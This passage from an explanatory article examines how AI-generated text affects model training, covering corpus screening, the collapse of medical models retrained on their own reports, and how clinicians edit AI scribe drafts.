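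Even deliberate use of generated data can go wrong if nobody checks it. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on mixtures of real examples from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA collection, and answers from an earlier fine-tuned copy of the model. They removed only overlong answers. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding about 1,024 generated ones improved the result. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always made it worse, and a set of only real examples could beat a mixture with ten times as many real examples. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to keep their human data and add to it. That prevents the worst outcome, but Kazdan and colleagues' result suggests that a team with plenty of good real examples is better off leaving out unchecked answers from its own model.

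### Screening a corpus before training

A developer who can't identify each AI-written page might still estimate how contaminated a whole collection is. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that measures how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences the text contains, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. AI text tends to score low on all three. The program compares the results with those for text from before generative AI and combines the differences into a single score. The developer can then delete the most suspicious blocks of text.

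Legal contracts and medical notes are repetitive even when people write them, so they may look like AI text. Myakala and colleagues set the program to flag 5% of clean collections, but with a simple threshold it flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones. A threshold calibrated on a separate set of clean documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% for every type. But apart from computer code, the test documents came from templates, so they are probably more regular than real contracts or notes.

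The program would also need a lot of computing time at scale. On one ordinary processor core, the three language models need roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours to screen a billion tokens. Using them only on borderline blocks cuts that time by about 62%. Graphics chips would be much faster, but the team had none to test.

To test for harm to a model, Myakala and colleagues then mixed eight invented facts into a small collection in which 70% of the text was AI-generated or deliberately repetitive, and fine-tuned a small language model on it. The model learned all eight facts with the repetitive text and seven with the AI text. Removing suspicious blocks did not improve these scores. When the program removed three quarters of the blocks, it started to delete the facts, and the scores fell to six and five out of eight.

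The team does not accept this result as evidence that contamination is harmless. The collection had only 37 blocks, so the model saw each fact often enough to memorise it whatever else was there. The experiment does not settle whether screening helps a model, but it shows that screening can hurt, because a program that deletes more than the contaminated share must delete some good text. A real developer would not know that share in advance. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) also found that nobody had thoroughly evaluated the methods proposed for filtering synthetic data.

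### Has the web harmed any deployed model?

No study has shown that AI-generated text from the web has made a deployed model worse. Turgeman and Tirer begin by observing that generative models continue to improve dramatically, although developers still train on uncurated data. If contamination were causing failures like those in the replacement experiments, they would be hard to miss.

The evidence doesn't rule out a smaller harm, because new models also benefit from more computing power, better filters and better training methods, any of which could hide a loss of a few per cent. The most similar documented case is "vegetative electron microscopy", but that error does not seem to have come from a generative model. Real damage is most likely in languages with little text online, such as Inuktitut, but nobody seems to have measured it there either.

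In principle, researchers could test the effect of generated pages directly by training the same model twice with a public recipe such as Olmo 3's, once on the full corpus and once without the pages that a detector flags. They would have to replace the flagged pages with others of the same length and subject, or the comparison would partly measure the loss of marketing copy. Ordinary benchmarks mostly test common knowledge, so they might show no difference even if the model trained on the full corpus had lost something. The researchers would also have to ask about facts that only a few documents mention, and count how many different answers each model gives to an open question.

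## Generated medical records and scans as training data

Doctors read earlier notes before writing new ones and often copy parts forward, and researchers later collect the same notes and X-ray reports to train medical models. AI now drafts some of these records. Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up, produced about one in twelve of the notes in a network of emergency departments between May 2024 and June 2025, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. According to its product page, cited in *The new narrative medicine*, the commercial scribe DAX Copilot was trained on over 10 million patient encounters. If a later scribe is trained on notes that DAX Copilot drafted, it will be learning from AI-generated text.

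### A closed loop of notes, reports and scans

He, Xiang and colleagues simulated that loop in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (January 2026). The team, led from the National University of Singapore, trained a first model on real patient data, then trained each new model only on the previous one's output, as in the Nature experiment on text. They continued for four rounds and analysed more than 800,000 generated items.

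| Task | Real data at the start | Change by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Writing chest X-ray reports without seeing the X-ray | 216,307 reports | Vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200 |
| Writing mixed clinical notes | 790 notes | Distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222 |
| Writing glaucoma notes | 1,000 notes | Vocabulary more than tripled, but diagnostic terms fell by 78.5% |
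| Writing reports from X-rays | 9,781 X-rays with reports | The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9% |
| Generating X-rays | 5,534 X-rays | The share showing men rose from 53% to 70% |

The model that wrote reports from X-rays trained on real images in every round, and only the reports were synthetic. It still ended up writing nearly the same text for every patient. The average report stayed at about 68 words, but this is weak evidence about the model because the team's settings forced every report to be between 80 and 120 tokens long.

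Most of the models are small or old. The largest, Qwen3-8B, has eight billion parameters.

### What happened to the collapsed lung

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It is a good finding to follow through the generations because it is uncommon and can be life-threatening, but the paper gives three conflicting accounts of what happens to it. According to the abstract, pneumothorax disappears from the generated content. In the safety analysis, the report-writing model's detection rate drops from 82% to 30%. In a count of how often each diagnosis appears, pneumothorax rises from 34.2% of reports to 95.2%.

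The rise is hard to believe, because the share of reports that called the X-ray normal was also 95.2%. The count probably included reports that mention a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) only to rule it out. Even the 30% may be too high, because the safety analysis looked for a negative word only in the 30 characters before each diagnosis. In a typical sentence such as "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "No" comes more than 40 characters before "pneumothorax". The program would have counted that sentence as detecting a collapsed lung, which may be why pneumothorax seemed to be better preserved than other findings.

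Detection of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) fell from 83% to almost nothing, and average detection of five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" for a patient who had one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Because average detection fell to 8%, the 40.3% is probably a share of all reports, including those on healthy patients. The rate among patients with a critical finding would then be far higher.

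The models that wrote reports without seeing an X-ray also lost rare findings. By the fourth round, the sampled reports contained no masses, nodules or fractures. Some of this loss may come from the settings the team used to generate text. They set the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours likely words, to 0.7. This raises each probability to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a report depends on one choice, between "no pneumothorax" with a probability of 95% and "small pneumothorax" with 5%. The chance of the second becomes

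0.05^1.43 / (0.05^1.43 + 0.95^1.43) ≈ 1.5%

Another setting dropped the least likely options once the others covered 95% of the probability. The model would therefore never write "small pneumothorax", and the next model, trained on its reports, could not learn the phrase. Real reports describe a collapsed lung in many ways, so the loss would be slower than in this example. Developers could reduce it by changing the settings.

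### How an average hides the loss

Rare findings barely affect an average score, as a test in live hospital care shows. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, used an AI system at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago, to draft X-ray reports and flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. The 97,651 X-rays included 33 such cases. The table compares the system with an imaginary one that never flags anything.

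| | Never flags | Actual system |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases found | 0 of 33 | 24 of 33 |
| Flags that did not meet the criteria | 0 | 54 |
| X-rays sorted correctly | 99.97% | 99.94% |

A system that never raised an alert would score higher than the actual one, because it would make 33 mistakes and the actual system made 63. But most of the actual system's mistakes were less harmful than missing a patient. Of its 54 extra flags, 32 were real collapsed lungs that didn't meet the criteria for an alert. Radiologists had described eight of the nine cases it missed as small, suspected or uncertain, and repeated training on generated data would probably lose faint cases like these first.

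He and colleagues' composite safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. It gives equal weight to detecting critical findings, not inventing findings, and the general usefulness of the report. Detection fell by 90%, but the score fell by only 55%, from 0.843 to 0.381. (Elsewhere the paper gives the fall as 70%, which does not match these scores.) The model kept its points for not inventing findings because its errors were mostly omissions.

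Measures of language can even improve. The later glaucoma models used a much wider range of words, but many of these had nothing to do with glaucoma.

Models can miss rare findings even when they haven't been trained on AI-generated data. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) tested programs that write reports on CT scans. The programs found between 0% and 8.8% of the rarer abnormalities and 19% to 30% of the common ones, but their reports, which were fluent and described mostly normal findings, still scored well on language. If hospitals filed such reports unedited, the next model trained on those records would have even fewer examples of rare disease to learn from.

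### Real data, more data and filtered data

He and colleagues tried three remedies on the small text model, GPT-2, with 5,000 reports per round. They mixed in real reports, increased the number of generated ones, or filtered what went into the mixture. The filter kept the generated reports that most resembled real ones, and it favoured unusual real reports so that rare cases would stay in the data. These are the results after four rounds:

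| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports (lower is better) | Different words in the output |
|---|---|---|
| All generated | 211.5 | 62 |
| All generated, growing to five times as many | 346.6 | 84 |
| A quarter real | 8.2 | 43 |
| A quarter real, with the filter | 8.1 | 93 |

The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4, so making a quarter of the training data real prevented nearly all the damage on that measure. Perplexity was 6.8 when half the data was real and 6.2 when three quarters was. Adding more generated reports made perplexity worse, presumably because they repeated the same narrow text.

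The vocabulary results are much less encouraging. The first model used several thousand different words. Adding real data without the filter reduced the vocabulary to 43 words, fewer than with no real data at all, and the filter raised it only to 93. The abstract's claim that mixing and filtering "effectively preserves diversity" is too strong for text. Models trained on mixed data could still predict real reports well, but the reports they wrote were almost as monotonous as before. The generation settings may be part of the cause, since they exclude unlikely wording however well the model has learned it.

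Mixing in real data helped more with generated X-rays. When half the training images were real, the share of men returned to 52.6%, close to the original. A filtered mixture with a quarter real images produced nearly the same image quality as an unfiltered mixture with half. Using five times as many generated images improved quality by only about 10% and left 74% of the patients male. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real X-rays brought no consistent improvement in the diagnostic programs trained on them.

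### What clinicians change before signing

In a hospital, a clinician reads, edits and signs the AI draft, a step missing from the simulated loop. To measure how much correction their models would need, the team asked two physicians to edit 100 discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. The summaries included four for each of 25 patients, one from each of four model generations, and the physicians did not know which model had written which.

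In this test, unlike the others, generation 1 is the model that learned from real summaries. The physicians changed 57% of its text, 65% of generation 2's, and an average of 88% in generations 3 and 4. These figures are the basis for the claim that the documentation became "clinically useless after just two generations", meaning two rounds of training on generated summaries. "Useless" is the team's description, not a rating by the physicians. If 57% of generation 1's text needed changing, the model was already poor before it trained on generated summaries.

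*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot of a commercial AI scribe with 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis. In the 960 notes with editing data, the median share of words changed was 9.0%, and physicians signed 14.9% of the notes without any edits. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words. Radiologists at Northwestern edited AI drafts much more heavily, making changes equal to 31% of the words in a typical chest X-ray draft and 63% for other X-rays.

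A low figure may mean that the draft was good or that the clinician was in a hurry. The Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts and found omissions in 18% and potentially serious errors in 5.3%. Omissions are hard to catch because there is nothing on the page to correct.

Clinicians' edits to AI drafts mostly concern medical content rather than style. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits and found that 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. Clinicians also add expressions of uncertainty more often than they remove them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the signed versions. In passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained expressions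 such as "possibly" where there had been none, and 3,135 lost theirs. Such edits counteract the feedback loop because they restore details and uncertainty that models tend to drop.

Review is still a weak safeguard against convincing mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found that doctors often edited AI notes from simulated consultations, but their edits did not significantly improve the rated quality of care.

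AI-drafted medical notes often contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and had AI reviewers check the unedited notes against the transcripts. The reviewers confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of 565 notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. The error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. In a sample of the suspected errors, changing only the reviewers' instructions moved the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

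### Signed notes as material for the next model

An error the clinician misses can spread long before anyone trains a new model, because other AI tools read the record. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added AI-written summaries to old hospital records and had seven models describe each patient's stay. The descriptions were slightly worse than when they added the same amount of copied human text. Having AI reword the copied text did not make the descriptions worse, so the problem was the content of the AI summaries.

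The same team also inserted a tentative mention of a diagnosis that the patient's record did not support. When the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, the principal model repeated it in 24.6% of cases, almost always as a possibility. Overall quality scores barely changed. A clinician checked 24 examples and considered only 14 of the inserted diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared, and five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

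Training a model on corrected notes can teach it to invent things. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines 30,000 encounters from a deployed AI scribe and estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain information the model never had, such as a recent test result. A model trained on those notes learns to add plausible details without evidence. In the same study, models trained on simulated edits to discharge summaries made more unsupported statements. Removing the edits that the model could not have derived from its input, and those that reflected personal style, kept much of the improvement without most of the harm.

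Hospitals are better placed than web developers to do this kind of sorting, because they can store the AI draft beside the signed note. Zhou and colleagues' comparison depended on such pairs. Permanent labels on AI-generated content are among the safeguards He and colleagues want, along with a minimum share of human-written data in retraining and a clinician's explicit approval before AI-generated documents reach patients. With stored drafts, hospitals could label which words a clinician wrote and which the clinician left unchanged from the AI draft. They would have to label the text before colleagues copied it into their own notes.

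The simulation probably overstates the near-term danger. Clinicians in the emergency network wrote more than 90% of notes without the scribe and could correct the rest. That is a larger human share than in any mixture the Singapore team tested. But half of the network's clinicians had already used the scribe, and that share may grow. None of these studies trained each model on the previous model's drafts after clinicians had corrected and signed them. The Singapore team had its physicians' edited summaries but did not train on them. Such an experiment would need many more edited notes and would have to count collapsed lungs separately from the average score.
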